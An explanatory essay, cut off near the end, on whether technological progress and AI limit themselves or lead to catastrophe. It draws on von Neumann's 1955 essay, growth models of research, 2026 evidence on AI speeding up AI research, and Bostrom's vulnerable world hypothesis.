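# Is technological progress, including AI, self-limiting or does it lead to catastrophe?

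## What the question means

Technological progress is the growth in what people can do with tools, machines and knowledge. Over the past two centuries it has made most people richer and helped them live longer, but it has also given a few governments weapons that can destroy a city in minutes. Scientists, philosophers and economists have long disagreed about where this leads. Some expect progress, or at least the damage it does, to reach a limit before anything irreparable happens. Others expect that a civilization that keeps inventing will eventually create something that destroys it. Catastrophe here means the collapse of civilization or human extinction, a much higher threshold than a war, a famine or a financial crash.

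Artificial intelligence (AI) has intensified the dispute. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls that nonsense. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions rather than two camps. Most of the underlying disagreement is older than AI, though, and is easier to follow if we set AI aside at first.

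### The gains that both sides accept

The world's population has grown from about 1 billion around 1800 to about 8 billion now, according to Our World in Data, a research group that publishes long-run statistics. World output per person rose 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, to nearly fourteen times its earlier level, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). Our World in Data's *Twice as long* estimates that at the start of the nineteenth century, average life expectancy was under 30 worldwide and no higher than 40 in any country. The world average was still only 32 in 1900, but it was 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*.

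The gains are uneven. Norwegians are on average more than a hundred times richer than people in Liberia or Burundi, and life expectancy fell sharply in China during the Great Leap Forward famine and in sub-Saharan Africa during the HIV/AIDS epidemic. But pessimists about technology usually accept that the gains are real and argue that the same process also produces dangers.

### Four terms

An interaction is *positive-sum* when its total gains exceed its total losses, so that everyone could come out ahead. Two neighbours who lend each other tools, instead of each buying a full set, are in a positive-sum arrangement. In *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020), Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, contrasts this with the zero-sum economy of the past, using the example of the Black Death, when people had an economic interest in others being worse off. Growth changed that. Between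 1950 and the late 2010s, world population roughly tripled while average income rose 4.4-fold. Our World in Data's *Which countries achieved economic growth?* calculates that average income would have fallen from $3,300 to $1,100 if the economy had not grown. A positive-sum change can still leave some people worse off. A new motorway that saves a million commuters an hour a week is positive-sum even if it ruins the innkeeper on the old road.

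A grass fire can illustrate the other three terms. A *natural barrier* limits a technology or its harms without anyone deciding to limit them, as a wide river does when it stops a fire. Physical law, cost, difficulty and distance can all be natural barriers. *Deliberate restraint* is a limit that people impose by law, treaty, norm or voluntary pause, such as a ban on campfires in dry months. *Containment* is broader and means keeping a dangerous capability from causing catastrophe by any means, including natural barriers, deliberate restraint, protection (a fire brigade) and luck (rain that happens to fall).

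### Two questions that people run together

"Self-limiting" can mean that progress stops by itself or that its harms stay limited by themselves. Writers on both sides often treat an answer about whether progress stops as an answer about whether its harms stay limited.

Whether technological progress limits itself and whether it leads to catastrophe are separate questions. If every laboratory in the world closed tomorrow, existing nuclear weapons could still cause a catastrophe. Progress could also continue forever with bounded harms, for instance if defending against each new weapon always cost less than the weapon itself. Similarly, Our World in Data reports that the United Nations expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion towards the end of the century, although no authority has set a ceiling. That growth may well end by itself, but its end would not determine how much damage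 ten billion people could do with the tools they have by then.

In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) saw a limit approaching, "not on technological progress as such" but on a safety factor that had kept the effects of that progress bearable.

### Why a good bet can end in ruin

"Positive-sum" and "ends in catastrophe" sound like opposites, and they are compatible. A little arithmetic shows why.

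The *hazard rate* is the probability of catastrophe in a given year, assuming survival until then. *Cumulative risk* is the probability that a catastrophe happens at some point during a period. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

Suppose that output grows 3% a year and that the hazard rate is 0.1%, so that each year people have a 99.9% chance of ending up 3% richer. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the hazard rate. If a catastrophe would permanently destroy all output, expected output after a year is 0.999 × 1.03, or about 1.029 times what it was. On that measure, each year is a good bet even when the risk of catastrophe is included. Yet the chance of surviving 100 such years is about 90%, and of surviving 1,000 about 37%.

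Expected output doesn't reveal the danger either. It rises throughout the thousand years because the futures in which civilization survives become so rich that they outweigh, in the average, the growing share of futures in which nothing is left. Anyone who bases the decision on expected output will take the bet every year and will probably lose everything.

Over long periods, survival depends most on whether the hazard rate rises or falls. Each row of the table starts from a hazard rate of 0.1% and gives the chance of survival.

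| Hazard rate | 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| Falling by 1% of itself each year | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Rising by 1% of itself each year | 84% | 15% | 0% |

In the falling case, the yearly risks add up to only about 10% however long civilization lasts. A constant rate, no matter how small, brings the chance of survival towards zero over a long enough period. Optimism about the very long run therefore requires a hazard rate that falls quickly. Economists have modeled whether growth itself raises or lowers the rate. A single invention could also push the rate close to 100% at once, if it were what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

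### Von Neumann's argument of 1955

Von Neumann helped found game theory and modern computing, and he worked on the hydrogen bomb. He was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when *Fortune* published his essay in June 1955. The essay was part of a series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980", and most of the other contributors were optimistic, according to The Free Press.

Von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* argues that geographical expansion used to absorb the tensions caused by new technology, and that the size of the Earth puts an end to this safety factor. The industrial revolution made energy cheaper, processes easier to control and communication faster, and each of these improvements made the other two more effective. Human reaction times and habits fix how long many activities take, so companies and armies mostly used the added speed to carry out larger operations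 in the same time. Each gain in speed therefore spread operations over more territory. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, there was still room for this expansion, and political units grew along with it.

He thought the military evidence was already clear. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to fight as separate units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. After 1945 aircraft and communications alone might have made Russia too small as well, and nuclear weapons completed this trend. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been fighting with the weapons of 1900.

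His other large example was climate. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and he expected people to start changing the climate deliberately within a few decades, at a cost comparable to building the railways. Measures in the Arctic could alter the weather of temperate countries, which would tie nations' affairs together more tightly than the threat of war had. Even the most constructive scheme of climate control would require knowledge that nations could also use for climatic warfare.

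Von Neumann held that the danger lies in technological power itself and not in a particular wicked invention, since the techniques that create the danger are themselves useful or closely related to useful ones. He concluded that banning the worst technologies would fail. The sciences are so intertwined that in the long run only a halt to all progress would work. A country that broke a ban would gain a military advantage, so somebody would have to enforce it worldwide, and an authority able to do that could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. Most important, in his view, prohibition went against the whole outlook of the industrial age, which people had held on to even through two world wars.

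He asserted inseparability more confidently than his evidence warrants. His main evidence was that military secrecy, in his experience, lasted perhaps five years. This is good evidence that knowledge leaks, but weaker evidence that a ban on building or using a known technology must fail, since such a ban does not depend on secrecy.

He preferred abolishing war to prohibiting technology, but did not count on it, because the revulsion against war that followed the First World War had faded within twenty years. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and that the only safety available was relative and depended on day-to-day judgement, which meant making a long series of small, correct decisions. The survival arithmetic shows how demanding this is, since the decisions never end and a single wrong one may be enough to cause catastrophe.

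Still, he ended hopefully, noting that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them, "after varying amounts of trouble". He thought nobody could ask for a complete recipe in advance, and that we could name only the qualities required: patience, flexibility and intelligence.

Von Neumann's hope is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. People passed the earlier tests while the safety factor still worked, and his main point was that it had stopped working. Several of his forecasts were also wrong (energy did not become free, and nobody steers hurricanes), but he had warned that most first guesses about such changes are mistaken, and his argument about room does not depend on those forecasts.

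### The positions, and what each must prove

People who think progress will *stop by itself* have to show that physical or economic limits will stop it, and that they will do so early enough to prevent catastrophe. If progress plateaus after the discovery of a cheap way to kill billions, the danger remains for as long as the plateau lasts.

A second group expects progress to continue but its *harms to stay limited*, because great destruction remains difficult or because each advance brings its own protection. This group can accept every forecast of rapid progress. It has to show that the middle row of the table applies, meaning that protection improves fast enough to keep shrinking the yearly risk, even from dangers that nobody has yet discovered.

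People who trust in *deliberate restraint* accept that neither progress nor its harms are self-limiting. To answer von Neumann directly, they must show that rivals can agree to give up something useful, check that the others have given it up, and keep this up for generations.

Pessimists have to show that progress will continue, that it will put a catastrophic capability within reach, and that containment will at some point fail. They don't have to say when this will happen or which invention will cause it. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes such a capability as a "recipe for ruin", a simple, inexpensive procedure that a small group with ordinary education and means could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI for several years, acknowledges that no such recipe is known today, but thinks somebody will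 probably find one if discovery continues under present institutions. Nielsen also thinks AI far beyond human ability would make this happen sooner.

Nielsen does not claim to have proved this. In his experience, whether people worry or dismiss the worry depends on whether they already feel that such recipes exist. He suspects that training explains much of this, since physicists and chemists have learned how much potential lies hidden in matter, while economists know more about scarcity. He points out that when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, they could tell him which materials would split and why the reaction would run away. Nobody has yet produced a comparable account for the general claim about technology. Nielsen argues that one may never come, because any route to ruin that people can already describe in detail took no superhuman intelligence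 to find, and those who do know of one have good reason to keep quiet.

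## Whether progress slows down by itself

The natural barriers people most often expect to stop progress are the laws of physics, shortages of energy and materials, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Their effect depends on how far away each one is and, for ideas, on whether AI systems can take over the search.

### Physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. Real chips will stop becoming more efficient well before they reach that minimum. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy that switching, wiring and leakage must use in the type of transistor found in nearly all chips today. They estimated that such chips could become about 200 times more efficient, which is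 between seven and eight doublings. If efficiency doubles every two or three years, chips would reach that limit around 2040 or 2045.

That is surprisingly soon for a physical limit, but the limit applies to only one kind of chip, doesn't prevent companies from building more chips, and doesn't cover software. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought on very little power, though nobody knows how much more than that it allows.

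Energy leaves even more room for growth. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or roughly tenfold each century, it would equal all of that sunlight in a little under 400 years. Heat would become a problem sooner, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. After two centuries of such growth, waste heat alone would warm the planet by about one degree, and after three centuries by around ten. Energy use on Earth cannot keep growing at this pace for more than a few centuries. But dangerous technology can arrive long before that limit, since people built the first nuclear weapons when they used less than a fifth of the energy they use today.

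### Resources

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, makes the best-known argument that materials will run short. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, industry used up the easily extracted resources and had to spend more and more capital extracting the rest, and output and then population collapsed during the twenty-first century. When the team doubled the stock of resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. They also calculated how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. Copper would last 21 years, or 48 if reserves were five times as large.

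Copper did not run out in 1993. Known reserves are now about three times what they were in 1972, because exploration, higher prices and better methods keep making more rock worth mining. The fivefold case allowed for new discoveries, and the collapse in the standard run was not yet due, so critics are a little unfair when they treat this as a refutation, as they often do. A better objection is that World3 contains no prices, so scarcity in the model does not push anyone to look for substitutes. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared the model with later data and found that two scenarios fitted about equally well, so the data could not yet distinguish the one that ends in collapse from the one in which technology softens the decline.

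In 1980 the economist Julian Simon tested the question by betting the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two of Ehrlich's colleagues that five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) would become cheaper over ten years, after inflation. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal, bought on paper. World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five prices fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was partly lucky in his dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet over the twentieth century and found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods.

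The bet showed that a growing population need not make metals scarcer within a decade. It could not test claims about pollution or the next two centuries. Neither side of this dispute gives much reason to think we will avoid catastrophe. If Meadows and colleagues were right, growth does limit itself, but through a catastrophic collapse. If Simon was right, people will invent their way around shortages, so shortages won't stop them from developing weapons either.

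### Harder ideas

The most carefully measured barrier is that discoveries require more and more research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) started from the identity that a technology's growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, and measured results with a metric suited to each field, such as transistors per chip, crop yields or years of life saved. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, their productivity must be falling.

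They found this almost everywhere. The density of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for decades, but doubling it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the United States, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), a critique of forecasts of explosive growth, notes that this means research productivity halved every 13 years.

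A short equation describes the pattern:

g = S^λ · A^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *g* is its growth rate and *S* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves. The return to research, *r* = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

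With λ set to 1, Bloom and his co-authors put β at about 3.1 for the whole economy and 0.2 for chips, so *r* is about 0.32 for the economy and 5 for chips. Chip research got much harder but its returns were still excellent, which shows that *r* can be far above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find (β above 0). Chips never set off a runaway process, because people did most of the research and doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers.

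As long as people do the research, the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows progress only if the number of researchers stops rising fast enough. The UN forecasts that world population will peak later this century, which implies that the number of human researchers will also stop growing at some point. On this model, progress would then keep slowing but never quite stop.

### When AI does the research

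The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The growth equation gives the condition for this to happen. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, and their research effort rises in step with their efficiency, so that *S* equals *A*. The equation becomes *g* = *A*^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β (*r* above 1) and fades if *r* is below 1.

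Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes one year. If λ = 1.2, then *g* = *A*^0.2, so each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 15% and the next takes 0.87 times as long. If λ = 0.8, then *g* = *A*^(−0.2), and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The table gives the total number of years.

| Doublings of *A* | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (32-fold) | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
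| 10 (about a thousandfold) | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 (about a millionfold) | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to less than eight years however many doublings there are, so in the equation *A* becomes infinite within eight years. Nothing real can become infinite, so some limit missing from the equation must slow the growth before then.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the dispute as a feedback loop working against diminishing returns. It argues that the loop should be taken seriously because, soon after AI can do AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and because software can improve without new factories.

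### Compute, experiments and delays

AI research also needs experiments, which require chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about a tenth of its 2024 research and development computing power for final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments.

If thinking and experiments count equally, and AI multiplies the thinking while the stock of chips stays fixed, research effort rises only with the square root of *A*. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the growth rate then falls as *A*^(−0.4), and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. Growth therefore slows in the case that previously exploded, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for it to keep accelerating. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, growth slows even more, because the fixed stock of chips limits research effort.

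The evidence on how far thinking can replace experiments is poor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on a few leading laboratories. Thinking and experiments substitute for each other easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

The stock of chips can grow, because more capable AI earns more money, which can pay for more chips. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a similar loop to argue that AI could bring explosive growth, meaning 30% a year for the world economy, even with Bloom's low figure of 0.32 for the return to research. If 1% more machines and AI workers directly adds at least 0.68% to output, the two effects together reach 1, as their argument requires. The Foundation for American Innovation replies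 that 0.32 would not hold once AI workers were plentiful, and that growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. There are also signs that the loop will slow down. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, the top laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the world has, but they may hold a much larger share of the world's supply within a few years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as total production, on which companies already spend close to a trillion dollars a year.

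In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example with *r* = 1.2, the eleventh doubling takes three months. If every doubling requires a new model and training one takes at least three months, the acceleration ends there, and progress settles at four doublings, or sixteenfold, each year. This is extremely fast but no longer an explosion in the mathematical sense.

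Delays are longer outside software. *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an opinion column in News India Times, points out that curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. It also cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that the Los Alamos laboratory accounted for just 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. The project needed those plants however brilliant its designs were. This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence alone can do anything, but a weaker one against acceleration in AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

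The loop could also run well for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes and AI improves only one. As the cost of that process approaches zero, the other accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost, and further gains in the first hardly matter. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. In Cunningham's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), the easy gains are in things like prompting, where an AI agent can try many ideas cheaply. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is harder to improve because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction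 will grow as people add more agents and computing power.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued against an intelligence explosion in the widely read *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and the July figure was no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. Public benchmarks had suggested about four hours for a model of that period. In November, Naam added data from Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which puts the benchmark-based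 estimates at 33 times the length measured inside OpenAI and 41 times that measured inside Google.

Naam concedes that the tasks differ, so the ratios mean little. The lack of improvement in OpenAI's figures is more informative, because they track the same kind of work over time. But those figures measure how far AI can go unaided, and the loop can strengthen while people remain in it. For example, an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes may still double a researcher's output.

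Naam also looked at whether using more agents could make up for this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* he finds that running many agents in parallel solves more problems in less time, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly, which corresponds to a low λ in the growth equation. He admits that he has less experimental data on this than he would like.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last, according to Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The rising cost shows that β is above zero, which few people on either side would deny. As with chips, it doesn't show whether *r* is above or below 1. Determining that requires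 estimates of both exponents and of how much research effort rises when AI improves.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to do this in September. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which is *r* in the simple equation;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

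They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and used its relationship to computing power to estimate the last number at about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15).

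Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so on these numbers AI progress was not yet sustaining itself.

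This result depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, though. Estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and even two that cover the whole training process disagree, at 3.5-fold and tenfold. If the tenfold estimate replaces the tripling and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. Other evidence points in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough and expect the 9% to rise as models improve. In a note on an earlier version of the work, two of them wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

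#### Has progress sped up?

Researchers can also look for acceleration directly, without using the parameters. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability. On three, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Several changes in training happened in the same few months, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them was responsible. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch estimates that the capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, which is fast but steady. Progress in public models therefore sped up around 2024 and has shown little sign of speeding up again.

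METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

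This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to matter, and it surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) Mowshowitz also explains that public data give a different picture because the case for a change of pace depends on unreleased models.

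However, the result depends on the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

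The 80% figure deserves particular caution. METR called it a guess, and a much better estimate would probably require running the company twice, once with AI assistance and once without. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a mathematical model that METR (2026) published in July, coding and other work cannot fully replace each other, so speeding up coding alone raises total output by less than the coding speedup. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 12 times as fast, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 12, or about 3.5. Waiting for experiments would reduce the gain further.

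METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion. Earlier in the year, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

#### Is AI research like mathematics?

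Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks the sceptics are using the wrong precedent. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he argues that AI goes from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever it can check its answers and practise thousands of times. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel expects AI to improve at AI research in the same way, because the results of that research can also be checked. He adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed and can run around the clock, so each automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

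This is a serious answer to Naam, since poor performance on research tasks today would be weak evidence of performance in three years. It depends on how much time and money it takes to check an idea in AI research. A computer can verify a proof or a small change to a program quickly. An idea about how to train the largest models may need an experiment that takes weeks and costs millions of dollars, because the results of small experiments do not always carry over. Having fifty times as many ideas helps less if there are no more chips to test them on. So Patel may well be right about part of the work, but the rest would then limit how fast research advances.

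Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could accelerate at coding and mathematics while improving slowly at messier work. They note, however, that a very strong narrow system might discover methods that carry over to broader tasks.

Forecasts differ. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In late September Clark co-wrote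 a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and others. According to Exame's report on it, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The paper's authors include people from rival companies and critics of those companies, which shows that concern has spread but does not make the extrapolations more reliable. The gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real research is a reason to doubt such dates.

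### Telling the two cases apart

A speed-up does not by itself show that *r* exceeds 1. If *r* is 0.8 (λ = 0.8 and β = 1) and AI assistance suddenly multiplies research effort by 2.2, the growth rate jumps to 1.9 times its old value, the figure METR found. If AI then keeps adding effort in proportion to its efficiency, the growth rate falls by 13% each time efficiency doubles. If the assistance stops improving, the growth rate halves with the next doubling. If *r* were 1.2 and AI kept adding effort, the growth rate would rise by 15% per doubling. One year of data is not enough to distinguish these cases, because METR's confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is far wider than the difference between them.

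Data from several successive generations of models could distinguish between these possibilities, provided that someone also records what went into each one. The most informative observation would be a doubling time that keeps shrinking while computing power and staff stay constant. At present all the inputs are growing at once, so it is hard to tell what causes the gains. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They would also like experiments that give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. Because these would be expensive, they suggest instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

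Such data would also show which kind of work is improving. If the gains keep coming from prompting and faster code while pre-training stays hard, that would suggest a temporary spurt. Gains in pre-training would suggest that progress is less likely to slow down by itself.

### Why a slowdown may come too late

Catastrophe depends on the level a technology reaches, while *r* only describes how its growth changes. In the table, the fading case still reaches a thousandfold improvement in 20 years. If the dangerous level is a hundredfold improvement, both the fading and the accelerating case pass it, the fading one in about ten years. Because growth never reaches zero in this model, only a slowdown that starts very early or is very steep keeps *A* below a given level for long.

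In Noahpinion, Smith makes the same point about AI without equations. He argues that at the present steady pace, AI will be superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years, whether or not anyone would call the process an explosion. Naam doubts that there will be a runaway loop, but he expects superhuman ability in the fields where results are easiest to check, including parts of coding. An AI could still be dangerous in those fields even if it stalled at everything else. METR's judgement of existing models illustrates that the level of danger doesn't always match the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

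The value of *r* still greatly affects how much time people have to prepare. If the acceleration sustained itself, several generations of AI would arrive in a short period, and laws, safeguards and institutions would have to keep up. On the figures in the table, people would have about six years before a thousandfold improvement if *r* is 1.2, and twenty if it is 0.8.

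## Whether some inventions would destroy the civilization that makes them

A slowdown protects people only if it comes before they invent something ruinous, so it matters whether such an invention is possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been various shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that would destroy the civilization that makes it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful about what they invent. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity's present strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ball.

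### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that making either one takes a huge and costly industrial effort. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb just by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

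Szilard could have asked other physicists not to publish, but few would have listened unless he explained why, and explaining would have spread the secret. With Einstein's help, he might have persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities would then have had to close their physics departments without a public explanation, and the physicists who lost their jobs would have speculated about the reason until some worked it out. Even if nobody in America talked, scientists abroad would have made the same discovery.

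The remaining option would have been to remove the ingredients. No civilization can give up metal, but after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, using police raids, paid informers and executions on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

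In 1933 nobody knew whether nuclear bombs would be hard to make, and nobody chose how hard they turned out to be. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that energy was not the obstacle, since the energy in a one-kiloton explosion costs roughly $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Expertise was not a reliable guide either. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, but he predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

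### The exact hypothesis

Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that continued technological development will at some point give people a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless by then civilization has moved far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly how the world works today, and it has three features:

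- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are involved.
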